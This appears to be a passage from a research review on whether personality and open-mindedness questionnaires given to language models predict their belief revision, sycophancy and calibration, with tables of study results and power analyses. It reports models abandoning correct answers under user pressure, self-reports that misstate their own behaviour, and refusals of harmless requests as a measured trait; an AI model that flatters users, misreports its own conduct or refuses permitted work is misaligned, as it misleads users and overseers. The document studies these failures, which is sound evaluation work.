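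The habit also carried over to other problems. After training on number games played with Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-8B did better at working out which objects activate a machine. It also got better at recovering from its own mistakes in mathematics. With five retries, it solved 60% of problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, up from 33% before training. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was small and not statistically significant.

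The ratio does not fully measure how well a model searches. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a triple that fits a guess can also refute it. If the real rule were "even numbers going up by two, all below 20", then 20, 22, 24 would fit the guess and get the answer "no". Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad. A model that proposed triples at random would also get a high ratio without looking for counter-evidence. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-14B without reasoning had the highest ratio of any model (0.72) but found only 23% of the rules, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning had the lowest (0.14) and found 41%.

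### Whether the tasks rank models alike

No published study appears to have given the same models all of these tasks, but there is good evidence on two of them. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a claim from a user and from a source described as reliable. Half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and 27% of sources' claims, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Two small open models also adopted sources' claims more often than users' claims.

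The four models tested by Ma and colleagues also fall in the same order on both of their measures.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

Four unrelated models would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, and two of these belong to the same family, so this table alone is weak evidence. Together with the results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, it suggests that models differ in a general readiness to change their answers. The tasks give similar rankings for how much models change their answers but different rankings for how well they perform. For example, Qwen3 8B is the best of the four at resisting pressure and the worst at accepting evidence.

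Some models may resist both pressure and good evidence because they are more confident in their first answers. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only users also made individual models less willing to believe reliable sources. Ma and colleagues improved both behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on examples of resisting pressure and of accepting evidence. On questions about obscure facts, its rate of giving way to pressure fell by 47 points and its rate of correcting mistakes rose by 14.

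The difference between the two rates is a better guide to good belief revision than either rate alone, and it can reverse a ranking. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but its two rates differed by 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, so it distinguished less between a user and a reliable source. If a questionnaire score tracked general readiness to change, a study that measured only one rate could report the score as a success or a failure, depending on which rate it measured.

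Rankings can also change with the subject matter of a single task. Under pressure, Gemma 3 4B abandoned 20% of its correct answers to numerical problems and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 87%, but on fact-checking questions Gemma abandoned 96% and Llama 91%. In MillStone, Llama 3.1 8B came third of five models on the full set of issues and last on the ten most divisive. Any comparison with a questionnaire therefore needs several kinds of subject matter, as well as tasks that cover the different parts of AOT.

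| Task | Part of AOT | What counts as a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Advice of stated accuracy | Confidence that fits the evidence | Confidence moves as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, whether or not the first answer is visible |
| Pressure and evidence | Changing one's mind for reasons | Few right answers abandoned under pressure and many wrong ones corrected after evidence |
| Arguments on contested issues | Fairness to both sides | Equal movement for equally strong arguments on either side; a high MillStone score is not enough |
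| Belief-R | Judging whether new information matters | High accuracy on both kinds of item, not just a high average |
| Long sceptical dialogues | Keeping a well-supported belief | The model keeps the claim in every run when it meets no evidence against it |
| Rule discovery | Searching for evidence against one's own view | The model finds the rule and tests cases that its guess excludes |

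## Whether scores predict differences in behaviour between models

A company choosing between five models could give each a 13-item open-mindedness questionnaire in a few minutes. Belief-updating tasks take far longer to build and run, so the questionnaire would save a lot of work if its scores predicted how the models performed on those tasks.

Nobody appears to have given several models a dedicated scale for actively open-minded thinking (AOT), need for closure or intellectual humility alongside updating or calibration tasks. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models a need-for-closure scale but no updating or calibration task. Triedman and Shmatikov measured how readily arguments change a model's stance but used no questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared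 questionnaires with sycophancy and calibration tasks. But both looked for the relationship within each model as its prompts and settings varied, so their results wouldn't show the company which of its five models to choose.

### Three models that took both kinds of test

The closest match is *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, in which Bilgin, Sami and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini the BFI-2 questionnaire and tested whether arguments changed the models' beliefs. The BFI-2's "Open-Mindedness" scale measures openness to experience, not actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

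The researchers assigned the model a belief in each prompt about a case in professional ethics, for example that an insurance agent who sold someone a policy had acted in bad faith. The prompt also told the model how open-minded to be, on a scale of 1 to 5. The model then read an argument against that belief and had to state whether it had changed its mind. The questionnaire scores, which run from 0 to 100, were as follows.

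| Instructed open-mindedness | Llama 3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | 29.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 47.3 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 39.7 | 57.0 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| 5 (very high) | 71.3 | 56.0 | 52.7 |

Llama 3.3 had the highest score at every level. At levels 4 and 5, Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often than Llama, despite scoring 15 to 18 points lower. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly above Phi-4 at level 4 but changed its beliefs less often.

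The same researchers ran debates between two copies of a model, both with the level 5 instruction. One copy started with the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other argued for a wrong answer. Llama gave up the correct answer in 18.4% of debates, Phi-4 in 18.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 3.2%. Since every change of answer was a mistake, GPT-4o-mini revised its beliefs best, although it had the lowest openness score at that level.

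This is weak evidence against the questionnaire, because three models would fall into any given order by chance one time in six, and all three are long out of date. But the debates show a problem that a larger study would also face. If the researchers had counted every change of mind as open-mindedness, they would have ranked GPT-4o-mini last because it kept its correct answers.

### A questionnaire written for language models

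Larger samples exist for other traits. When a human questionnaire fails to predict what models do, the reason may be that human traits are the wrong categories for describing models. To rule out that explanation, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes the results. A few items are close to the subject of belief revision. One is about whether the model tends to agree with a user's opinion when it should object, and another is about whether it hedges when it is fairly sure of an answer.

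The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and Contreras averaged the answers. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with. Factor analysis sorted 100 of these into five traits.

The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual standards of psychology. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.930 for every trait, and models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated with their scores from the other 15 at 0.965 or more.

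Contreras tested the models' behaviour by sending each one 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collecting five replies to each request, 2,500 in all. Three AI models each rated all the replies on the five traits, except those from their own developers' models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, chosen to cover every model and every request. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

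| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges' ratings | People's and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
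| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings of them was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and AI judges agreed with each other much more closely, so the models did differ in ways that observers could detect. The mismatch between self-reports and people's ratings was clearest for guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below the average model on the self-report, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick scored a little below average on the self-report, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above.

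Verbosity was a partial exception, with the highest correlation of the five (0.40), although the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as verbose didn't write noticeably more words (a correlation of 0.12), but they did make somewhat more unrequested offers of further help (0.35). This trait might do better than the others because ending every reply with an offer is a simple, countable habit that a model can report without looking bad. Belief revision is harder to count, and a model that admitted to ignoring evidence would look bad.

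### Two warnings for anyone testing an AOT scale

For each of the other 60 items, the model read a description of a situation and chose which of four replies it would be most likely to give. These scenarios covered the same 12 themes as the agreement statements, so the two formats should have ranked the models similarly, but the correlation between them averaged −0.067. For example, which model appeared most inclined to refuse depended on which format Contreras used.

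Some of this may be noise, since each theme had 20 statements but only five scenarios. Still, both formats were self-report and covered the same habits. AOT questionnaires consist entirely of agreement statements. If one model scores higher than another on such a questionnaire, a researcher should therefore check that the order is the same in another format before looking for any link with behaviour.

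The other warning concerns AI judges, whose ratings of responsiveness correlated with the models' self-reports at 0.53, while people's ratings correlated with them at only 0.18. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042) and remained after Contreras controlled for the replies' length, formatting and use of exclamation marks. Contreras treats the pattern as suggestive, because 25 models are too few to rule out that a single factor underlies the self-reports and both sets of ratings.

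If the pattern is real, it could mislead researchers studying open-mindedness. Suppose a researcher has models discuss a contested question and asks an AI judge to rate how fairly each one treats the opposing side. The judge's ratings might match the questionnaire scores because both are higher for models that sound like good assistants, even if people's ratings of the same conversations were unrelated to the scores. Tasks with known correct answers avoid this problem because researchers can check whether a model corrected a mistake without judging the tone of its reply.

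None of the five traits is belief revision, and neither people nor judges rated whether a model had changed an answer for good reasons. But the study does show that a questionnaire can have excellent reliability and almost no predictive validity, even when its items describe a model's own typical behaviour. Its categories came from models, so the poor result can't be due to human categories, as it might be for a human questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports a related mismatch for established questionnaires. Models' answers to items about the same trait correlate closely, but the probabilities with which they generate text don't group by trait.

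### Endorsing a rule and recommending it

Contreras's items require a model to report its own habits, which it has no obvious way to observe across thousands of separate conversations. Most AOT items are claims about how people should think, so a model could answer them sincerely without any information about itself.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used statements of this more general kind in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They started with 260 statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote 155 of them as recommendations. For example, a statement about trying to see things from the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people do so.

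The researchers then had a language model turn each recommendation into 16 short requests for advice. Each request offered two actions, one that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked each request, which left 2,262, and ten people said which action they preferred. All ten would have turned down the Iceland trip, but Grok 4 recommended booking it.

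Each of the 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and Gemini 3 Flash identified which action each answer recommended. The researchers compared these recommended actions with the models' ratings of the original 155 recommendations. They used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model can reasonably depart from a general rule when one action is plainly better.

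All 25 models scored below the midpoint on the impulsiveness questionnaire, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. Questionnaire scores also often failed to predict which models would recommend actions reflecting a trait more often than others. When the researchers added back the scenarios they had left out, the relationship was even weaker.

The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems. A person can believe that people should usually think before acting and still recommend acting in most of a set of dilemmas, because whoever writes the dilemmas decides how tempting each option is. If the flash sale had lasted a week, more models might have advised waiting. How the models rank against each other is better evidence, since they all faced the same dilemmas. But Taubenfeld and colleagues plot the rankings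 without reporting correlation coefficients for them, so it is hard to tell whether the relationship between scores and behaviour is weak or absent.

The prompt also forbade models from recommending both actions or neither. Without that rule, most models hedged and the judge had little to score. The rule would be a serious problem in a study of open-mindedness, because a well-calibrated adviser should sometimes decline to commit.

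Researchers could easily apply the method to AOT items such as "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." A matching scenario might describe a user who loves a flat and asks whether to read the previous tenants' complaints or sign the lease tonight. A model that endorses the item and then recommends signing would be inconsistent in a way that matters to users. The scenario still wouldn't measure belief revision, because the model would be giving advice about someone else's beliefs rather than correcting an answer of its own.

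### A more encouraging result from altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared self-reported altruism with choices in 24 models from nine providers. The models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. They also chose three times in each of 17 scenarios between an option that benefits oneself and one that benefits others. In one scenario, a friend has $100 and can keep it all or donate it all.

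Self-report and choices correlated at 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66, p = 0.081). The correlation is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, but Andric rightly warns against treating this as evidence of no relationship. The interval includes zero, but also correlations well above any that researchers have found between AOT and behaviour in people.

One reason to expect a higher correlation for altruism than for belief revision is that the admirable answer is obvious in both halves of Andric's study. Generosity looks good on a questionnaire and in a choice about $100, so a model that tends to pick whatever looks good will score high on both. The model can't succeed this way in an updating task. It has to work out whether a museum catalogue or an annoyed user has given it a reason to change its answer, and a tendency to pick answers that look open-minded could just as easily lead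 it to give in to the user.

Andric puts more emphasis on a different finding, that models claim more altruism than they show. Their average questionnaire score was 5.65 out of 7, which is 77.5% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. They chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference of about 12 percentage points a "virtue signaling gap" and proposes using such gaps as a standard measure of alignment.

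However, the two percentages are in different units. The 77.5% means that a model agreed fairly strongly that it is altruistic, not that it will behave altruistically on 77.5% of occasions. If Andric had used smaller sacrifices, the models would probably have chosen them more often, which would have narrowed the gap without any change in the models. An AOT study would have the same problem. A score of 70 out of 78 doesn't predict what share of its mistakes a model will correct, so the study could test only whether models with higher scores correct a larger share.

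A fairer test would ask the model to predict its behaviour on the same scale used to measure it. Before an updating task, a researcher could ask the model how many of its ten wrong answers it expects to correct after reading a reliable source, and then count the corrections. This would still be self-report, but about a specific task. Kocielnik and colleagues note that in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, while intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about 0.47.

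### What 25 models can show

An average correlation of 0.09 is low, but even a personality questionnaire that worked as well in models as it does in people might produce only 0.20, and AOT scores predict behaviour only slightly better than that in people. Samples of 24 or 25 models are too small to distinguish correlations of this size from zero.

With 25 independent models, the correlation in the sample has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true correlation would have to be higher, about 0.53, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, because the sample correlation will often fall below the true one. If the true correlation were 0.20, the chance would be about 16%.

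| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 106 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 194 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Small samples also exaggerate the relationships they detect. If the true correlation is 0.20 and only values above 0.40 count as significant, every significant positive result from a 25-model study will be at least twice the true value. A small sample can also get the direction of a relationship wrong. In the eight-model pilot for Andric's paper, a word-association test of altruism correlated with altruistic choices at −0.63, which would suggest that models with warmer associations behave more selfishly. In the full sample of 24, the correlation was 0.22.

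Contreras's average is more informative than the result for any single trait because it pools five traits. Its confidence interval ends at 0.18, so a moderate average relationship is unlikely. The intervals for individual traits are much wider, reaching 0.46 for responsiveness and 0.47 for boldness. These results suggest that self-reports are usually a poor guide to models' behaviour, but they don't rule out a correlation of 0.3 for a sixth trait, such as AOT.

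Unreliable measures also make a relationship harder to detect. In Contreras's study, the questionnaire was almost perfectly repeatable, but people's ratings of the models had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62. Even a perfect relationship could therefore have produced correlations of at most 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The maximum for verbosity was at the low end of that range, so its observed correlation of 0.40 was 71% of the maximum. Correcting for unreliability leaves the other four correlations between −0.18 and 0.26, so noisy ratings don't explain why they are so low.

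An AOT study would need to make the same calculation for its updating tasks. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.93 and the tasks 0.50, the highest correlation the study could expect to observe is √(0.93 × 0.50), or about 0.68. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.20. With 25 models, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the true correlation were at least about 0.78, which is implausible for any questionnaire.

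Testing more models would help, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tag questions affect sycophancy, covers 106. But many models are closely related. If they resembled one another as much as the invented families of four in the earlier design-effect example, 106 models would provide only as much information as about 38 independent ones, and the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.44. Contreras's 25 models include three or four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so they also provide less information than 25 independent models would.

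Trying many measures of belief revision to compensate for a small sample raises the chance of a false positive. If a study compares one AOT score with six unrelated tasks, and the score predicts none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is about 26%. Researchers should therefore name their main measure in advance. A sensible choice would be the difference between how often a model corrects its mistakes and how often it abandons right answers.

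### Capability as a rival explanation

If a large study found that models with higher AOT scores were better calibrated, general capability might explain the correlation. More capable models may be better both at recognising which questionnaire answers people admire and at judging when they are likely to be right.

Some evidence supports each half of this explanation. Contreras cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, who found that more capable models had a stronger tendency to give socially desirable answers. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, the more powerful model in each of two pairs scored lower on the main dimension that runs through their 45 questionnaires. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Lower scores on this dimension go with more agreement with socially desirable items, and the need-for-closure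 scale correlated very strongly with the dimension. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a need-for-closure score could partly reflect how powerful a model is.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models with fewer than 25 billion parameters were often barely more likely than chance to side with a clear majority of people. The largest models did so much more reliably, though some still went against the majority in 15–20% of cases. When a sample mixes models of such different sizes, any two measures that improve with size will probably correlate with each other. However, Contreras found no significant relationship between a model's size and its self-reported traits, although the groups were so small that this is weak evidence.

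A partial correlation estimates the relationship between two things that remains after removing what each shares with a third. For an AOT score, calibration and capability, it is

partial correlation = (r<sub>score, calibration</sub> − r<sub>score, capability</sub> × r<sub>calibration, capability</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>score, capability</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>calibration, capability</sub>²)).

Take three invented correlations, with higher values meaning better calibration. The score correlates with calibration at 0.5, which would be a striking result. The score correlates with capability at 0.7, and calibration correlates with capability at 0.6. Then

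partial correlation = (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.36)) = 0.08 / 0.571 = 0.14.

Most of the apparent link between questionnaire scores and differences in behaviour between models has disappeared. A study would need about 400 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting what remains.

Even 0.14 might be too high, because researchers can't measure capability perfectly. Suppose the score is related to calibration only through capability, so that the two correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the researchers' benchmark has a reliability of 0.70 as a measure of capability, it will correlate with the score at 0.59 and with calibration at 0.50. Controlling for the benchmark then leaves a partial correlation of about 0.18, even though the true one is zero. Researchers should therefore expect a small leftover correlation whether or not AOT scores add any information about calibration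 beyond capability.

The confound can also work in the opposite direction. If developers trained their most capable models to avoid strong claims, those models might choose "agree slightly" on AOT items and score lower despite being the best calibrated. The overall correlation between scores and calibration could then be near zero, even if the two were positively correlated among models of equal capability. Researchers could detect this if they measured capability, but otherwise they would conclude that the questionnaire is useless.

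In the invented example, capability alone explains 36% of the differences in calibration, and adding the AOT score raises this to about 37%. The questionnaire therefore adds little for someone who already has a general benchmark result, even if they only want to predict behaviour and don't care where the correlation comes from.

The scores are less useful to the company with five candidates, because it has probably shortlisted models of similar capability. If it picked two models at random from the whole market, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the higher scorer was better calibrated about 67% of the time. Between two equally capable models, the partial correlation of 0.14 applies, and the higher scorer would be better calibrated about 54% of the time.

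## Whether scores track updating and calibration within one model

After choosing a model, a company still has to write a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It could draft ten prompts, give the model an open-mindedness questionnaire under each, and keep the one with the highest score. That would make sense only if a prompt that raises the score also makes the model handle evidence better.

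How well scores rank different models doesn't show whether they track changes within one model. Suppose a change of prompt raises model A's score from 50 to 60 and the share of mistakes it corrects from 60% to 70%. The same change raises model B's score from 80 to 90 and its share from 30% to 40%. Score and behaviour rise together within each model, yet model B scores higher and corrects a smaller share of its mistakes. Kocielnik and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared neuroticism scores with risk-taking in a card game. Among 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as the researchers expected. But when one model's neuroticism score changed from one setting to another, its risk-taking didn't change correspondingly.

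To study a single model, researchers have to make its answers vary. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues combined three system prompts with three temperatures and ran each combination three times, for 27 sets of answers per model. One system prompt was empty and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions", so none gave a model any reason to be more or less open-minded.

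Most of the resulting variation may therefore be noise. Kocielnik and colleagues used almost the same settings and found a correlation of 0.01 between the openness to experience scores that each setting produced in different conversations. If a score doesn't repeat, its failure to predict behaviour is only weak evidence against the questionnaire, because there was no stable difference to predict from. Character descriptions raised the correlation to 0.61, so they provide a fairer test.

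### Broad traits and calibration

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from a small Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer systems have replaced all of them, and none was a reasoning model.

Besides risk-taking and stereotyping, the researchers measured three things that bear on belief revision:

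- **Calibration.** The model answered factual questions in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Half of the questions included made-up names, to see whether the model would claim to know about things that don't exist.
- **Consistency of confidence.** The model saw the question and its own answer and rated its confidence again.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had backed the opposite choice.

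None of these tasks gives the model evidence. They can show whether it is overconfident or changes its answer to match someone's opinion, but not whether it corrects a mistake when given a good source.

For each model and task, the researchers estimated how behaviour changed with each questionnaire score, then compared the direction of the change with the one they expected from studies of people. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with the 50% that would occur by chance.

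If scores and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the associations should have been significant. The share was higher, so either they are related or the 27 runs are less independent than the analysis assumes. But a relationship doesn't help the company with ten prompts if its direction is unpredictable, because a higher score could go with better behaviour in one model and worse behaviour in the next. Openness to experience had the largest share of significant associations (31.7%), but only 42.1% of those were in the expected direction.

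The results for openness look better when the researchers pool several models. In the table, a negative number means higher openness went with less of the fault, as the researchers expected from people. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Fault | All 12 models | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | +1.80 | +2.52 | +2.60* |
| Inconsistent confidence | −1.56 | −4.01 | −5.65 |
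| Sycophancy | −4.70* | −3.41 | −5.27* |

Higher openness scores were associated with less sycophancy in every group, the study's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to use such a questionnaire. They were also associated with more overconfidence, so a prompt chosen for its openness score might make a model less sycophantic but worse calibrated. The pooled figures may not hold within a single model, because the analysis adjusts for temperature and prompt but apparently not for model. Differences between models could therefore account for part of each figure.

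Larger models came somewhat closer to the human pattern. Across all traits and tasks, 82% of the associations for Qwen3 235B were in the expected direction, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3 figure was clearly better than chance. Current models might do better, but one good result among 12 is weak evidence for that.

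### Instruction tuning raises openness scores

The same researchers compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five answers varied about 40% less.

Han and colleagues found a strong association between openness and tuning (p < 0.001). They used a logistic regression to predict from the scores whether a model was tuned, and the coefficient for openness was 1.48. Each extra standard deviation of openness therefore multiplied the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by e<sup>1.48</sup>, or about 4.4, with the other scores held constant. Han and colleagues misread the coefficient when they describe the tuned models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness.

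Tuning may have changed how the models describe themselves, or only how they answer questionnaires. Eight of the ten openness items in this questionnaire are forward-keyed, so a stronger tendency to agree would also raise the score. The researchers ran the behavioural tasks only on tuned models, so the study can't show whether these models also became less sycophantic or better calibrated than their base versions.

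### Asking about one specific behaviour

The earlier study might have failed because it used questions about broad traits, which rarely correlate with a single action above about 0.20 even in people. People's intentions to do a particular thing correlate more strongly with doing it, at 0.47 in a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Their specific questions come from Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people's actions depend largely on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. One Big Five item is about whether the respondent is talkative, while an item on intention reads "I intend to follow independent judgement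 consistently when answering moral dilemmas".

Each model rated two policies for each task. For sycophancy, the policies were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. The model then did the same kind of sycophancy task as in the earlier study, with 52 moral dilemmas, and the researchers scored how closely its behaviour matched its ratings. They ran the task both in the same conversation as the questionnaire and in a new one.

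| Task and type of question | Shared conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude to the policy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy, intention to follow the policy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking, intention to follow the policy | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The Big Five did far worse. In a shared conversation, the best trait for each of these tasks correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task in a single model, three were significant, which is fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

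In the shared conversation, the sycophancy result is 0.47, the same as the human figure, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure comes from many people who differ in how strongly they intend to do something. The model figure comes from one model at a time, rating two opposing policies in 27 settings each.

Suppose that, in every setting, a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 out of 7 and its intention to defer at 4. After rating independence it never defers, so its behaviour matches that policy 100% of the time. After rating deference it defers on 43% of dilemmas, so its match rate is 43%. All 54 pairs of ratings and match rates then fall on two points, which gives a correlation of 1. But the data provide no evidence that a rating of 6 predicts different behaviour from a rating of 5.

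The real sycophancy data looked much like this. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the points for each policy formed a separate cluster, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two policies. They also checked whether settings with a bigger gap between the two stated intentions had a bigger gap in deference, and found a correlation of −0.02. A company comparing ten similar prompts needs to detect these finer differences, and the questionnaire didn't detect them for sycophancy.

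### How a questionnaire changes the next answer

Self-reported sycophancy stopped correlating with sycophantic behaviour in separate conversations because the models' behaviour changed, not their self-reports. Between the two arrangements, self-reports correlated at 0.59 and behaviour at −0.02.

The researchers attribute this to priming, in which earlier text in a conversation influences what the model does later. On average, the models deferred to the user on 0% of dilemmas after rating the policy of independent judgement, 43% after rating the policy of deference, and 55% in a new conversation with no questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from almost never deferring to doing so on at least three-quarters of dilemmas.

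A questionnaire can have this effect without mentioning the task. After the models had filled in the Big Five questionnaire, which covers traits such as talkativeness, carefulness and anxiety, they deferred on only 17% of dilemmas. So filling in the questionnaire changed their behaviour a great deal, although their trait scores predicted almost nothing.

This is a serious problem for a study of actively open-minded thinking (AOT). A researcher who gave a model 13 statements about revising one's conclusions, then tested its belief revision in the same conversation, would be testing a model that had just read those statements, unlike the model users talk to. A safety team that relied on the shared conversation in this experiment might have recorded no sycophancy in models that gave way to users about half the time.

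When the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation between specific self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Compared with a shared conversation, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 235B's correlation was almost as high as Claude's in the shared conversation, at 0.72, but fell to −0.14 in separate ones. A researcher therefore can't tell from a shared conversation which models will stay consistent across separate ones.

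### Why the honesty result is provisional

The honesty correlation fell much less, from 0.67 to 0.53, and is the result most relevant to calibration. The task is the two-step confidence test from the earlier study, with 30 questions. It measures the Brier score of the first confidence rating and the change in confidence between the two ratings.

That change isn't belief revision, because the model learns only its own answer between the two ratings, which wouldn't change a Bayesian's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its own answer can still make a model more confident without any evidence. The honesty measure therefore captures how well confidence matches accuracy and how steady confidence is, but not whether the model responds properly to new information.

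The two honesty policies are to report calibrated confidence and to keep confidence stable. A perfectly calibrated model that sees no new evidence should follow both at once, whereas with independence and deference, following one policy more means following the other less. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to rule out response bias by subtracting a model's answers about one policy from its answers about the other, which works only if the policies are opposites. For honesty, the subtraction gave a correlation of −0.37, which they decline to interpret. They call the honesty result provisional because this check isn't available.

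Three models also account for most of the 0.53 average. In separate conversations, the honesty correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. The method of averaging gives extra weight to correlations near 1. If the other eight models had all been at zero, it would still give 0.44, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary average. So 0.53 doesn't describe a typical model. It would be fairer to say that only a few models show a close correlation between their stated attitude to confidence and how they report confidence.

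Even so, this is the best evidence in either study that self-report can track something related to calibration when the model can't see its earlier answers. The self-report questions were about reporting confidence on a set of knowledge questions. An AOT questionnaire is much more general, and the most similar scales tested, the Big Five, failed to show this link on the same task.

### Giving the model a character

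Personas should be a stronger test than changes of temperature, because they give a model a reason to answer differently. Han and colleagues told models to be, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", in three styles of prompt. Each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was in the prompt by 37 to 81, depending on the style. Each extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.38. The effect on sycophancy was significant in at least one style, but the persona changed the models' self-descriptions far more than their behaviour.

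Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 characters, including a retired Saudi businessman who follows the telecoms market and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The characters made self-reports more repeatable, as the openness figures show, but they did not restore the overall correlation in any model that had lost it in separate conversations. The sycophancy correlation went from −0.07 to 0.09, and the honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. However, the characters may have varied in the wrong ways, since there is little reason to expect a bus driver to defer to users more than a businessman does.

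A third study seems to contradict both. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 characters who ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Thirteen small open models rated each character on 40 agreeableness items, then played the character while users stated opinions and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more often, with correlations from 0.22 (MiniCPM4 8B) to 0.87 (Llama 3.1 8B). In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was negative (−0.48).

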